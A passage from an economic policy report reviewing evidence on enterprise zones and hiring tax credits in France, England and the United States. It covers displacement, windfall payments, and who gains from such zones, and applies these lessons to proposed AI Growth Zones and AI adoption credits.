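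France gave firms a much stronger reason to move than California did. Its *Zones Franches Urbaines* (urban tax-free zones) offered firms with fewer than 50 employees relief from profit, business and property taxes and from social contributions for five years or more. In 2007 the state spent about €1,800 per worker in these zones, compared with about $240 per worker in California's zones in 2005. Mayer, Mayneris and Py (2015), in *The impact of Urban Enterprise Zones on establishment location decisions*, followed 172,443 establishments that opened in or moved to 59 municipalities between 2002 and 2007. Part of each municipality became a zone in 2004. The chance that an establishment chose that part rose by 2.4 percentage points from a base of 8.9%, which amounted to about 12 extra establishments a year in each municipality. Firms too large to qualify did not respond, so the tax relief probably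 caused the change.

But the municipalities as a whole attracted no more establishments than those that received a zone only in 2007. Mayer and his co-authors concluded that the zones' entire gain came at the expense of other parts of the same municipality. This comparison can't establish that by itself, because even if every extra establishment had been new, the municipal total would have risen by only about 2%, and the margin of error was about 3.5% either way. Their other results make the conclusion more convincing, since the effect was almost four times as large for relocating establishments as for new ones, and it was stronger in industries where moving is cheap.

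*Place-based tax exemptions and displacement effects* (Givord, Rathelot and Sillard, 2011) compared the 2004 zones with deprived areas that the government had passed over, and found a similar result. Neumark and Simpson report that the number of businesses rose by about 5% to 7% in the zones and fell by a similar proportion in the 300-metre-wide rings around them. The losses through relocation were statistically significant, but the employment estimates were too imprecise to show how many jobs moved.

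The evidence on England's newer enterprise zones is cruder because it consists of job counts without a comparison group. In 2011 the government forecast 54,000 new jobs by 2015. Centre for Cities, a think tank, found that the first 24 zones had added only about a quarter of that number by 2017, and that at least a third of those jobs came from businesses that had moved in. Local Government Lawyer's *Most Local Enterprise Zones have failed to significantly improve employment* gives a total of 13,560. BBC News' *Enterprise zones 'failed to deliver' jobs boost in England* gives 17,307 for the same research and includes a government figure of 38,000.

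The share of jobs that moved into a zone is a poor measure of displacement. Some businesses that moved in would have chosen the same site without the zone, and some new businesses would otherwise have opened nearby. But in the British zones of the 1980s, between 50% and 80% of businesses had relocated there, and Neumark and Simpson note that the government phased out the programme in response to this finding.

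### Studies that found no losses nearby

John Ham's team, whose large estimates for American zones the last section described, found no evidence of displacement. The team compared the tract nearest to each zone with the second-nearest, and the nearest tracts did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison would have missed displacement if both tracts had lost jobs to the zone.

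The California evidence is stronger. Neumark and Simpson describe how Neumark and Kolko widened their comparison ring from 1,000 to 2,500 feet and, in another test, left out the 100 feet nearest the boundary. Neither change altered the results, which suggests that the zones neither helped nor harmed the surrounding streets. But California's zones had not gained jobs, so the lack of displacement there is weak evidence about a programme that does attract firms.

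The type of firm also seems to matter. Einiö and Overman cite research on a British investment subsidy for manufacturers, which raised employment without detectable losses in nearby areas, possibly because manufacturers, unlike hairdressers, seldom depend on customers a few streets away. But a study of investment aid along West Germany's former eastern border found that income and jobs had moved across the edge of the subsidised area.

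Even when activity moves, the country can gain if clustering makes firms more productive. The gain is:

productivity added where the firms arrive − productivity lost where they leave

If a firm helps its neighbours equally wherever it is, the gain to the area it moves to cancels the loss to the area it leaves. Neumark and Simpson explain that total output rises only if activity moves to where the benefits of clustering are greater. For example, ten specialist firms in ten towns might do little for one another, but in one town they could share suppliers and recruit from one another. That argument might support bringing firms together from across a country, but it does not support moving them 300 metres, since they would have had the same suppliers and workers at the old address.

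### When moving jobs is worth paying for

A government might move jobs deliberately because a job can be worth more in one place than in another. Suppose a £1 million subsidy moves 100 jobs from a town with 3% unemployment to one with 12%. In the first town, 80 of the 100 workers soon find other jobs, so employment falls by 20. In the second, many people are looking for work, and the employer's hiring raises employment among residents by 60. The subsidy created no new jobs, but 40 more people are employed, at a cost of £25,000 each. If the jobs had come from another town with 12% unemployment, employment there might have fallen by 60, and the subsidy would not have raised total employment.

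This defence therefore holds only if the place that loses jobs is clearly better off than the place that gains them. Poor neighbourhoods tend to be next to other poor neighbourhoods, so small zones often fail this test. Einiö and Overman found that the areas losing jobs to the English programme were, on average, distressed too. The new jobs must also go to people who would otherwise have been out of work. Unemployment did not fall in the supported English areas, and What Works Growth's *Area based initiatives UK Local Enterprise Growth Initiative LEGI* takes this as a sign that employers hired people from elsewhere.

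Moving jobs a short distance is easier to justify where residents cannot easily travel. Mayer and colleagues describe French districts that major roads or rivers cut off from the rest of their municipality. Someone without a car may be unable to reach an employer across a motorway but could reach the same employer on the estate. But the tax relief seems to have worked least well in such places. Another team found that the French zones had more effect where they were less isolated, and Mayer and colleagues found a stronger response in the less depressed zones. In the Paris region, unemployed residents did find work slightly faster after the zones began, but only in the short run.

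### Which AI activities could move

Small AI companies resemble the firms that moved most readily in France. They need desks, computers and a few skilled people, and they can often change offices without losing customers. If an AI Growth Zone offered them cheap premises or tax relief, many of its tenants would probably come from elsewhere in the same city region. A larger company could transfer an existing team from another site.

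Data centres can move too, but over longer distances. A developer needs land and a very large power connection, so its alternative to a zone is probably another site with available power, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away. Measuring changes in rings around the zone would not detect the loss at that site. The country gains investment if the zone supplies power that no developer could otherwise have used, or attracts a company that would otherwise have built abroad. If the zone only moves one project ahead of another in the queue for the same grid capacity, it delays investment elsewhere.

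Help with adopting AI often goes to businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, accountants and estate agents. The closest precedent for this is the English business-support programme. An accountancy firm that uses AI to cut its prices may grow by taking clients from firms in neighbouring areas. Customers would still benefit from the lower prices, but this kind of growth is a poor way to raise employment.

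Any displacement caused by an AI Growth Zone would probably be smaller and harder to detect, however, because less money is available. At its peak, the English programme spent about £71 a year for each working-age resident. The £5 million available to an AI Growth Zone would come to a one-off £50 per person in an area with 100,000 working-age residents. What Works Growth's *Enterprise zones may increase employment* also warns against assuming that older results will repeat, because England's recent zones are in faster-growing places than earlier ones. A zone in a growing town may take fewer jobs from its neighbours if they are short of workers anyway, but the case for moving jobs there is also weaker.

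## Payments for investment that would have happened anyway

A zone can waste public money even if it draws no jobs or investment from neighbouring areas. If a firm would have hired the same people on the same site without a tax credit, the credit only adds to its profit. How much of a programme's budget goes to such windfalls depends on its but-for share, the proportion of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the incentive.

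### Cost per job claimed and cost per job caused

Governments usually calculate the cost per job by dividing the money they paid by the number of jobs that firms claimed or promised. Route Fifty's *Tax Incentives Fail to Spur Broad Economic Growth, Study Finds* (2020) covers deals worth more than $5 million that American states and cities made with individual companies between 2002 and 2017. The average deal was worth $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $120,000 a job. The figures come from Slattery and Zidar's *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (2020), which also estimates that the typical state's incentives for firms amount to nearly 40% of its corporate tax revenue.

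A job costs $120,000 only if none of the companies would have created the jobs without a deal. Otherwise:

cost per job caused = cost per job claimed ÷ but-for share

| But-for share | Large company deal ($120,000 per job claimed) | Hiring credit ($3,000 per job claimed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120,000 | $3,000 |
| 50% | $240,000 | $6,000 |
| 25% | $480,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | $1,200,000 | $30,000 |

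When the but-for share (the share of jobs that the incentive caused) falls from 100% to 90%, the cost of each job caused in the large deals rises by about $13,000. A fall from 20% to 10% adds $600,000. Small errors in estimating the share therefore matter most when it is low, as it usually is for hiring credits. Freedman and Neumark cite estimates that often more than 90% of the money pays for hires that firms would have made anyway. In a favourable assessment of a Michigan programme, the credit was decisive in 8% of cases, and the evaluators thought 4% was more typical. Neumark (2013), in *Spurring Job Creation in Response to Severe Recessions*, applies those shares to a California credit of $3,000 for a worker employed all year, and calculates a cost of $37,500 to $75,000 for each job caused.

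Hiring credits can still be cheaper than the alternatives, because each payment is small. Neumark estimates that credits focused on the unemployed cost roughly $9,100 to $75,000 per job. The comparable range for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers, is $50,000 to $117,000, although raising employment is not its only purpose. People in new jobs also pay more tax and claim less unemployment benefit, which lowers the net cost. Neumark calls these calculations suggestive, not rigorous evidence. A credit that costs $75,000 per job is expensive if the job lasts only as long as the credit, since a government could employ someone directly for a year for less.

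A more generous credit doesn't necessarily make each job it causes cheaper. Suppose a zone has 1,000 jobs paying £30,000 each and, as before, a 10% cut in labour costs leads firms to employ 5% more people. A 7% credit on every job would add 35 jobs and cost £2.17 million, or about £62,000 per job caused. Doubling the credit would add 70 jobs and cost £4.49 million, or about £64,000 per job caused. The but-for share nearly doubles, from 3.4% to 6.5%, but the payment for each job that would have existed anyway also doubles.

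The cost falls if the government stops paying for existing jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, replaces the 20 who leave each year, and would add four more under any version of the credit. A credit for every employee would pay for 104 people, one for every new hire would pay for 24, and one for net growth would pay for four. The federal New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978 paid for net growth. It covered half of the first $4,200 of each new worker's wages, but only at firms whose employment grew by more than 2%. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated that 67% of its payments went to jobs that firms would have added anyway. At that rate, a $3,000 credit would cost about $9,100 per job caused.

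Even a credit for net growth pays windfalls to firms that were expanding anyway. It also offers nothing to a shrinking firm that might have kept a few more people with help. The evidence that the New Jobs Tax Credit raised employment is limited. Firms that knew about the credit grew faster than others, but growing firms had more reason to find out about it.

### How many decisions incentives change

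The broadest review of how often incentives change firms' decisions covers tax breaks and grants that American states and localities give to individual firms. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018) collected 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of decisions about where to locate, whether to expand or whether to keep jobs, so at least three-quarters of the firms would have made a similar decision without the money.

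Bartik also sorted the estimates by their likely bias. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, most of the estimates probably overstate the effect, and the median of that group was 23.5%. The studies with no obvious bias had a median of 3.4%, and the median of all the estimates was 12.7%. The average incentive package costs more than it is worth if the effect is 3.4%, but produces a slight net benefit if it is 12.7%. Most evaluations could not settle a difference of nine percentage points, so they cannot show whether a typical incentive is a good use of public money.

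These shares don't carry over directly to every subsidy. A deal worth $120,000 a job probably changes more decisions than a typical one. The shares also describe firms' choice of a particular place. If a grant brings a factory to Ohio instead of Indiana, it was decisive for Ohio, but the United States gains nothing unless the factory does better in Ohio. A national government should therefore expect a lower but-for share than a state does.

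### Who collects by-right incentives

By-right incentives tend to pay most to the projects that need them least. Suppose a zone offers a credit worth 5% of any investment, and three companies are considering projects there:

| Project | Investment | Expected profit without the credit | Credit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | £10 million | £1 million | £500,000 | Goes ahead either way |
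| Workshop | £2 million | −£60,000 | £100,000 | Goes ahead because of the credit |
| Bakery | £2 million | −£300,000 | £100,000 on offer | Does not go ahead |

The government pays £600,000 and causes only one project, the workshop. The warehouse company keeps its whole credit as extra profit, while the workshop uses £60,000 of its credit to cover a loss. An official who knew these figures would offer the warehouse nothing, but a by-right rule must treat all three projects alike. The capital gains tax relief that Opportunity Zone investors receive has a similar bias because it is worth more to people with larger gains.

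Tax credits also favour firms that already owe tax. In California, a profitable company could use its zone credits at once, while a new business with no profit had to carry them forward until it owed tax. The stock of unused credits grew from $48 million in 1997 to $553 million in 2003, according to *California's Enterprise Zone Program* (2005), a presentation by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal advisers.

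Companies with assets of at least $1 billion received 57% of the zones' corporate tax benefits in 2003. By 2007 their share was 74%, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Enterprise Zone Program* (2010). The California Budget Center, a research group, noted that fewer than one in 200 corporations filing tax returns in the state were that large. Companies of that size have tax staff who can find and claim credits, whether or not their hiring managers have heard of them. Their share alone doesn't prove that the payments were windfalls, though, because big companies also employ many people.

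The credits that firms claimed years after hiring someone are better evidence. Taxpayers claimed $170 million by amending old returns between 1999 and 2003, which led the Legislative Analyst's Office to call the programme "more of a reward than an incentive". That is about $34 million a year, while all of California's zone-type programmes cost $318 million in 2003. Some of these firms may have known about the credit when they hired and filed late, but the figure leaves out firms that claimed on time for hires they would have made anyway.

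Employers that already hired many low-paid workers locally could meet the Texas hiring rule without changing their recruitment, and the rule probably attracted large retail chains. Communities nominated firms and the state limited their number, so qualifying did not guarantee payment. Letting officials choose firms therefore does not prevent windfalls if the rules favour firms that would qualify anyway.

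Reporters at a Syracuse newspaper found long-standing businesses in New York's Empire Zones that had reincorporated to claim the benefits for new firms, a practice known as "shirt-changing" (Renwick 2007, *New York's Empire Zone Program*). In the Altamont Enterprise's *NEIP listed as shirt-changer*, a state official explains that a company filed papers claiming it had started with no employees, so adding one person counted as a 100% increase. One property company with two full-time employees expected a tax break of $658,402.

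In 2009, New York passed a law that let it expel firms for shirt-changing, and used it against several. In *James Sq. Assoc. LP v Mullen*, a state appeals court ruling on five expelled firms, Green (2011) wrote that the practice creates an illusion of new jobs and investment. The firms did not dispute that they failed the new rules, but argued that the state could not apply those rules to a tax year that had already ended. The court agreed, partly because the firms had relied on the credits in making their decisions. A 2005 reform had achieved little because existing firms kept their benefits. By 2008 the program's annual cost had reached $582 million, up from $30 million in 2000, according to the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog.

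Some businesses did not have to change their paperwork, because officials redrew the zone to include them. Renwick counted 42 boundary changes in Monroe County in little more than a year. The only justification for 25 of them was that buildings on the added land were vacant, and nobody had promised jobs or investment there.

A 2004 state audit that is often cited against Empire Zones measured whether firms kept their job promises, not the but-for share. The Associated Press' *Comptroller's Audit Critical of Empire Zones* (2004) reports that 47% of the businesses receiving tax breaks had created fewer jobs than they promised. A firm that missed its target may still have hired some people because of the credit, and a firm that met its target may have done so without it.

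### What stricter rules cost

Governments can reduce windfalls by narrowing the rules, but this also discourages firms that the credit might have influenced. California narrowed its rules in 2013, when it replaced its zone credits with the New Employment Credit. Employers had to be in a designated area, increase their total employment and hire someone full-time from one of five groups, such as the long-term unemployed. They had to reserve the credit within a month of hiring and could not claim it on an amended return. The starting wage had to be at least 150% of the state minimum, and the credit covered only 35% of pay above that level.

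California expected its hiring credit to reduce revenue by $91 million in the first two years, but valid claims came to about $1 million, from 62 businesses, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Hiring Tax Credits* (2018). The credit was small for the workers it was meant to help, at 6% of pay on a wage of $20 an hour and about 3% on $18. The rules were also hard to follow, and 83% of the taxpayers who claimed the credit made invalid claims. In 2014, employers reserved credits for 11,554 new hires but received them for only 901. The office suggests that some employers may have hired people because they expected to receive the credit. If so, the state gained those hires without paying for them, but employers are unlikely to keep making that mistake.

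Paperwork is a bigger problem for small firms because much of its cost is fixed. If a claim takes £3,000 of staff time and the credit is £1,000 per hire, a firm that hires two people would lose money by claiming, while one that hires 200 would spend 1.5% of its credit on the claim. Neumark reports that employers claimed one narrowly targeted federal credit for fewer than 15% of eligible hires, but claimed the simpler New Jobs Tax Credit for about half. Rules that exclude windfalls can therefore leave a programme to large firms, which are the most likely to have received windfalls without those rules.

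Rules can also backfire. Paying only for new hires can encourage employers to churn through workers, and limiting a credit to disadvantaged workers can stigmatize them. Gary Burtless's voucher experiment is strong evidence of stigma. A randomly chosen group had no voucher to show employers and didn't know they were eligible for the same hiring credits, yet they had the most success finding work. A credit for hiring anyone unemployed carries less stigma, especially in a recession, when employers can infer less about a person from a lost job.

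### What a credit for AI adoption would pay for

No evaluation described here tested a credit for adopting AI or training staff to use it, but the evidence on hiring credits gives good reason to expect large windfalls. Firms that already buy AI tools would be the most ready to claim. Suppose a government refunds 20% of spending on AI. An insurer that already spends £100,000 a year would receive £20,000 without changing anything. A plumbing firm that spends £5,000 for the first time because of the credit would receive £1,000. The government would pay £21,000 in total for £5,000 of new spending.

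Paying only for increases in spending, as the New Jobs Tax Credit did for employment, would work less well for AI. Most firms' workforces grow slowly, so a 2% growth threshold excludes many of them, but spending on a new technology can grow quickly without a subsidy. If the insurer had already planned to double its AI budget to £100,000 and the credit led it to spend £105,000, the government would subsidise a £55,000 increase, though the credit had caused only 9% of it.

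Firms could also relabel what they already do, much as New York companies re-registered as new ones. A supplier might add an AI feature to its accounting software so that customers could claim the whole subscription. An employer might describe its ordinary staff induction as AI training. A strict definition of what qualifies would limit this, but it would favour firms that can afford advisers. Existing local AI programmes are less exposed to relabelling than a general tax credit would be, because the American training grants and much of the British funding go to selected projects. Sales tax exemptions for data centres raise the same problem and involve far larger sums.

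A government could test whether an AI credit worked by comparing firms that received it with similar firms that could not claim it. Counting claims or asking recipients whether they had needed the money would not show this. If a programme had more applicants than money, the government could pick the recipients by lottery. Suppose 1,000 firms win the credit and 1,000 lose. A year later, 400 winners have adopted an AI tool and claimed £2,000 each, while 360 losers have adopted one without help. The credit has caused 40 of the 400 adoptions, so the but-for share is 10% and each adoption it caused cost £20,000. If only 100 losers had adopted a tool, the share would be 75% and the cost about £2,700.

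Without a lottery, evaluators could compare firms just above and just below a size limit for the credit. They could also check how many claimants had bought AI tools before the credit existed. If most had not, and adoption rose faster among eligible firms than among similar ineligible ones, large windfalls would be unlikely. That would not show that workers had gained, because an adoption credit makes software cheaper and leaves the cost of employing people unchanged. Evaluators would need to track the employment and pay of everyone who worked at either group of firms when the credit began, including those who later left.

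## Who gets the gains: residents, commuters, newcomers and landowners

A zone can cause new investment, take none of it from neighbouring areas, and still do little for the people who lived there when it began. The benefit may instead go to commuters who take the new jobs, newcomers to the area or landowners. Economists call this division of a subsidy's benefit its incidence, and it depends largely on how easily people and firms can move.

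### How a wage gain turns into rent

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 rented homes that cost £5,000 a year each. In 400 of them, somebody works in the neighbourhood for £20,000 a year. A subsidy then raises pay by £2,000 for anyone who both lives and works there. The result depends on how many outsiders would move in for the extra money:

| | Rise in yearly rent | Household with a subsidised worker | Household without one | All landlords |
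|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many outsiders would move in | £2,000 | No change | Loses £2,000 | Gain £2 million |
| Few outsiders would move in | £200 | Gains £1,800 | Loses £200 | Gain £200,000 |

If outsiders care only about pay and rent, they keep bidding for homes until the higher rent cancels the higher pay. Rent is a quarter of pay in this example, so a 40% rise in rent wipes out a 10% rise in pay. The 600 households without a subsidised worker are worse off, and some of them leave. Workers who can use the subsidy move into their homes, which raises the neighbourhood's employment rate even though no original resident has gained. If most people have strong reasons to live where they do, rent hardly changes and the workers keep most of the extra pay. Newcomers also push up rents less where developers can add homes cheaply.

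The example assumes that workers receive the whole subsidy, but most zones pay employers. An employer that gets a $3,000 credit for hiring a resident could pay that person $18,000 for a job that pays a commuter $15,000, and spend the same on each. Employers may have to do this if residents are hard to recruit. If many residents are looking for work, an employer can pay them $15,000 and keep the credit. Other firms that want the same profit will then compete for premises in the zone, and property owners there can charge more.

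### Wage gains in the first Empowerment Zones

The best evidence that a zone can help its residents comes from the first round of urban Empowerment Zones, which the federal government created in 1994 in Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York, and Philadelphia with neighbouring Camden. The zones had just under 700,000 residents in total, and their average poverty rate was 48%. Employers could claim a hiring credit of up to $3,000 a year for each worker for up to ten years, a large subsidy in places where the average worker earned about $16,000 a year.

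Each zone also had up to $100 million in block grants to spend on local projects. By 2000 the six had spent $386 million, including $83 million on helping businesses to borrow, $76 million on social programmes, $71 million on housing and $48 million on workforce development. The cities reported that the grants had attracted more than seven times as much outside money, but federal auditors doubted the figures. Even counting this reported outside money, spending on workforce development came to only about $260 a year for each unemployed resident.

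Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, compared 234 tracts in these zones with 1,429 tracts that cities had nominated unsuccessfully or that joined the programme later. They gave more weight to the comparison tracts that most resembled the zones in 1980 and 1990. They used confidential census records of where each person lived and worked, information that most zone studies lack.

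Jobs in the zones grew by 12% to 21% more than in the comparison tracts. Zone jobs held by residents grew by about 15% to 18% more, though this estimate is only borderline significant. Among residents who worked in their zone, weekly wages rose by 8% to 13%. Rents and population hardly changed, while homeowners reported that their houses had gained about 30% in value. Busso and colleagues converted these results into dollars, once with their central estimates and once with the least favourable values in their margins of error:

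| Group in 2000 | Central estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000 residents working in the zones | +$109 million a year | +$38 million a year |
| 141,000 residents working elsewhere | +$118 million a year | No gain |
| 366,000 commuters into the zones | +$70 million a year | No gain |
| 190,000 renting households | −$5.5 million a year | −$67 million a year |
| 46,000 homeowners | +$1.35 billion in house values | +$500 million in house values |

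Most of the central estimate of $296 million in extra pay comes from small percentage gains for the two largest groups of workers, and neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero. The firmest result is the gain for residents who worked in their zone, about $2,800 each a year. After allowing for rent, the 90% interval for their gain is 3% to 25%. But only about one in five employed residents worked in their zone. In the pessimistic case, renters as a group pay more in extra rent than those workers gain in pay.

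The rise in house values is less certain than it looks, because the census asks owners to estimate their home's sale price. Recent buyers, who should know the market better, reported smaller gains. Homeowners can also spend a gain in house value only by selling or borrowing, while tenants have to pay a higher rent at once. Rents may have risen later, since some tenants may have had rent control and recent arrivals seemed to pay slightly more than before.

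These results are more persuasive than most positive findings about zones because the comparison areas followed similar paths before 1994, and the zones began to pull ahead only around 1997, when more firms had started to use the credit. Busso and colleagues also found no comparable gains in similar poor tracts elsewhere in the winning cities, so a citywide boom is an unlikely explanation. But only six cities won zones, so the margins of error are wide. The estimates also count jobs that moved in from neighbouring tracts, where other research found losses about as large as the zones' gains.

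### When paying for existing jobs is not a waste

Subsidizing a job that already exists creates no new jobs, but it can still help if the goal is to raise poor workers' incomes and the worker receives the money. Busso and colleagues therefore measured how much of the hiring credit's cost benefited no one.

Suppose the credit raises pay in the zone by $3,000. A resident who already works there is $3,000 better off. Another resident likes her job outside the zone and would need $2,900 more to leave it. She switches, the government pays $3,000, and she is only $100 better off. The other $2,900 compensates her for a change she would rather not have made. Some people who switch need almost no persuading and others only just accept, so on average about half of what the government spends on them is lost:

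share of the credit lost ≈ ½ × growth in subsidised jobs

The credit covered about 60% of the residents working in the zones. If firms using the credit accounted for all of the 15% growth in residents' zone jobs, subsidised jobs grew by 25%, and the loss was about 13% of the $55 million that firms claimed in 2000. Less favourable assumptions about the response, and about the economic cost of raising the taxes to pay for the credit, increase the loss to 48%.

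The calculation leaves out the block grants, which cost more than the credits. If the grants raised productivity by improving streets, safety or local services, commuters' pay should have risen too. It rose by 0.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that increase was real and lasting, it was worth more than the grants cost. But Busso and colleagues could not rule out that the cities had wasted all of the grant money.

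### House prices and better-off newcomers

Hanson (2009), in *Local Employment, Poverty, and Property Value Effects of Geographically-Targeted Tax Incentives*, concluded that the same zones had raised property values and had no effect on employment. He suspected that the government had chosen areas that were likely to improve anyway, since it judged applicants partly on their ability to create jobs. He therefore used a factor that had nothing to do with an area's prospects, whether its member of Congress sat on the powerful House Ways and Means Committee. Areas represented on the committee were more likely to win a zone. Much of the New York zone, for instance, lay in the district of Charles Rangel, a committee member.

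A simple comparison with the runner-up areas suggested that the zones raised residents' employment rate by two percentage points and cut poverty by two. When Hanson used only the part of zone selection that committee membership predicted, the estimated employment effect was zero and poverty rose by two points, though both estimates were imprecise. Median property values rose by more than $100,000. He argued that employers kept the credit because they could claim it without adding staff, and that it then went to landowners as employers competed for sites.

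This account is coherent, but the evidence for it is weak. Committee membership is the same for whole groups of neighbouring tracts, and once Hanson allowed for that, its link with winning a zone was no longer statistically significant. He also could not rule out that the employment and poverty estimates based on committee membership were equal to the ordinary ones. The property figure is too large to believe as an average for all six cities. In Busso and colleagues' figures, an owner-occupied home in the zones was worth about $104,000 in 2000, so a $100,000 effect would mean that it was worth almost nothing without the zone.

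Changes in who lived in the zones pose a more serious challenge. Reynolds and Rohlin compared the full income distribution in the zones with that in runner-up areas, which they weighted to have the same mix of incomes in 1980 and 1990 (*The Effects of Location-based Tax Policies on the Distribution of Household Income*, 2013; final version 2015). The zones raised average household income by about $2,000 but the median by only about $250, which was not statistically significant. A few high earners can raise the average without changing the income of the household in the middle.

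The share of people with household incomes above twice the poverty line rose by 1.9 percentage points more in the zones than in the comparison areas. The share of households with incomes above $100,000, roughly four times the average income before the programme, rose by 0.8 points more. A $3,000 credit could not have raised a poor family's income to that level. The share of adults with a bachelor's or graduate degree also grew by nearly two points more, which is hard to explain unless graduates had moved in.

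The share of people with incomes below half the poverty line fell by 5.1 percentage points in the zones, but by 6.2 points in the comparison areas. The improvements were also concentrated in the parts of each zone that were initially less poor. Reynolds and Rohlin could not follow individuals, so they do not know whether the poorest residents lost income, stayed while others left, or were joined by other poor people. But if the original poor residents had gained much, the share of people in deep poverty should have fallen faster in the zones than in the comparison areas.

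These findings partly fit the wage gains that Busso and colleagues estimated. Both teams found more graduates in the zones. Busso's team also adjusted wages for age, education, sex and race, so newcomers with degrees cannot be the whole explanation for the rise. The one in five employed residents who worked in the zone could have earned more, while other residents, with or without jobs, gained little. But newcomers may have been more ambitious or better connected than earlier residents with the same education, which census data cannot correct for.

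Reynolds and Rohlin (2014) also used property values and wages to estimate how much more attractive the zones had become, and found a notable improvement for firms but only a modest one for residents. The zones therefore improved as places by several measures, but the evidence that poor residents benefited is limited to those who had or found a job inside a zone.

### Later zones with smaller grants

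Congress later created more Empowerment Zones, along with Renewal Communities, which offered a smaller hiring credit of up to $1,500 and other tax relief. Fifteen later urban zones each received $22 million in grants over ten years, compared with up to $100 million for each of the first six. *The Impact of Place-Based Employment Tax Credits on Local Labor* (Tong and Zhou, 2014) used tax records to compare postal codes in these later zones and communities with similar ones elsewhere, after the hiring credits became available in 2002. It found no significant increase in the number of residents with jobs.

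Total wages paid to residents rose by 7.5% in Renewal Communities and 12% in the later Empowerment Zones. The credit is unlikely to explain most of that rise. Before it began, the firms that later claimed it employed about 15% of the zone residents in the sample, so the 21% rise in total pay at those firms would have raised the overall total by only about 3%.

At firms that claimed the credit, the number of employees living in the zones rose by 14% in Renewal Communities and by 21% in Empowerment Zones, relative to other firms. Tong and Zhou interpret this as evidence that the credit works where employers use it. But those firms also took on 17% to 19% more people who lived outside the zones, for whom they received no credit. The credit might have helped them expand in general. Firms that were already growing might also have had more eligible hires and so more reason to claim it.

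Without the large block grants, zone designation did not visibly raise employment among residents. That doesn't prove the grants caused the earlier gains, because the later zones were in different places, the national economy was weaker, and the tax data left out many large companies.

### Commuters and the New Markets Tax Credit

The New Markets Tax Credit subsidises business investment in low-income tracts but places few limits on whom the businesses hire. A subsidised hotel or clinic therefore counts as a success for the tract even if all its workers commute from the suburbs.

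Much of the best evidence comes from the economist Matthew Freedman, who compared tracts just on either side of the eligibility cutoff. In *Teaching new markets old tricks* (2012), he found modest improvements in neighbourhood conditions, some of which reflected changes in who lived there rather than gains for existing residents. In *Place-based programs and the geographic dispersion of employment* (2015), he found that workers in the new jobs came largely from better-off areas. He had no records linking employers to their employees, so this evidence is less direct than that for the Empowerment Zones. The pattern is similar in Opportunity Zones, where fewer than one in eight new jobs went to people from low-income areas, according to the Better Cities Project's *Opportunity Zones and the limits of place-based development policy*.

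Other assessments of the New Markets Tax Credit are more favourable. Ionescu (2021) reports in *New Markets Tax Credit 'Does What it Promises, Most of the Time'* that an Urban Institute study of 5,746 investments found more jobs and higher incomes in the places that received them. These findings are consistent with Freedman's, because commuters can fill new jobs and better-paid arrivals can raise local incomes. Route Fifty's commentary *Is the New Markets Tax Credit Program Helping Low-Income Neighborhoods?* (2021) also credits the programme with significant job creation, but calls for changes to extend its benefits to more residents.

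### What residence rules cost

The most direct way to steer jobs towards residents is to pay only when a firm hires one. Florida's hiring credit required workers to live in the zone, while Colorado had no residence rule, as Freedman and Neumark describe. French urban tax-free zones gave firms relief from wage taxes only if they hired at least 20% of their employees locally, according to Neumark and Simpson. Empowerment Zones were stricter than most, paying only for people who both lived and worked in the zone.

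Limiting the Empowerment Zone credit to zone residents kept its cost down. About 404,000 people worked in the first six zones in 2000, and more than 90% of them were commuters. If firms had claimed an average of $2,500 for 60% of all these workers, the credit would have cost about $600 million a year instead of $55 million, and most of the money would have subsidised commuters.

The rule also limited the credit to about 5% of the zones' jobs. A firm with 20 employees might have had one or two who qualified, and it had to check where they lived and notice when they moved. As with other credits, large firms were more likely to claim, and jobs grew mainly at businesses that already had at least six employees. In a survey that Tong and Zhou cite, 49% of establishments in the first zones did not know about the credit in 2000, six years after it began.

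Employers got no credit for residents who worked just outside the zone, or for workers who moved out of the zone but kept their jobs there. Newcomers qualified as soon as they moved in. To help the original residents, a government could instead cover people who lived in the area before it announced the programme, and let them stay eligible if they moved or worked elsewhere. This rule would do less to attract firms to the zone.

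### Who would gain from specialist AI jobs

The model behind the Empowerment Zone results treats residents and commuters as interchangeable workers. That is a reasonable approximation for many jobs in shops, warehouses and kitchens, where a $3,000 credit could lead an employer to hire a resident instead of a commuter, or to pay a resident more. *Targeted Business Incentives and Local Labor Markets* (Freedman 2012) found that state zones in Texas raised employment among residents, but that the new opportunities were mainly in lower-paying industries.

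The approximation fails for specialist AI work. An AI company might open an office in a zone, creating 200 jobs that pay £80,000 each. A local bookkeeper who has just lost her job cannot start as a machine-learning engineer next month. A £3,000 credit would not persuade the company to hire her, because it would cover less than 4% of the salary and hiring someone who can't do the work would cost far more. If ten of the jobs go to existing residents, 120 to commuters and 70 to people who move in, the area gains 200 jobs, 80 of them held by people who live there, but only ten go to the people the programme was meant to help.

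The 70 newcomers would then need homes. If the town had plenty of empty flats, they might spend money locally and hardly affect rents. If it had few, they could outbid the laid-off workers and push up their rents, while those workers earned no more than before. Average pay would rise in both cases. A strict local hiring rule would not fix this quickly, because the company could not find enough qualified residents and might open its office elsewhere. Training would have to come before the hiring, or the rule would have to cover jobs that residents could do sooner, such as security, catering and building maintenance.

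Landowners could gain more from an AI zone than they did from a hiring credit, because an employer can claim a hiring credit at any address in a zone, while a large grid connection serves one site. If faster power and planning let a developer open a data centre two years early and earn an extra £10 million, the developer would be willing to pay up to £10 million more for that site. When few other suitable sites have power, the owner can charge most of that extra amount, so most of the value of the public help goes into the land price before anyone starts work there.

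## Opportunity Zones: the largest recent test

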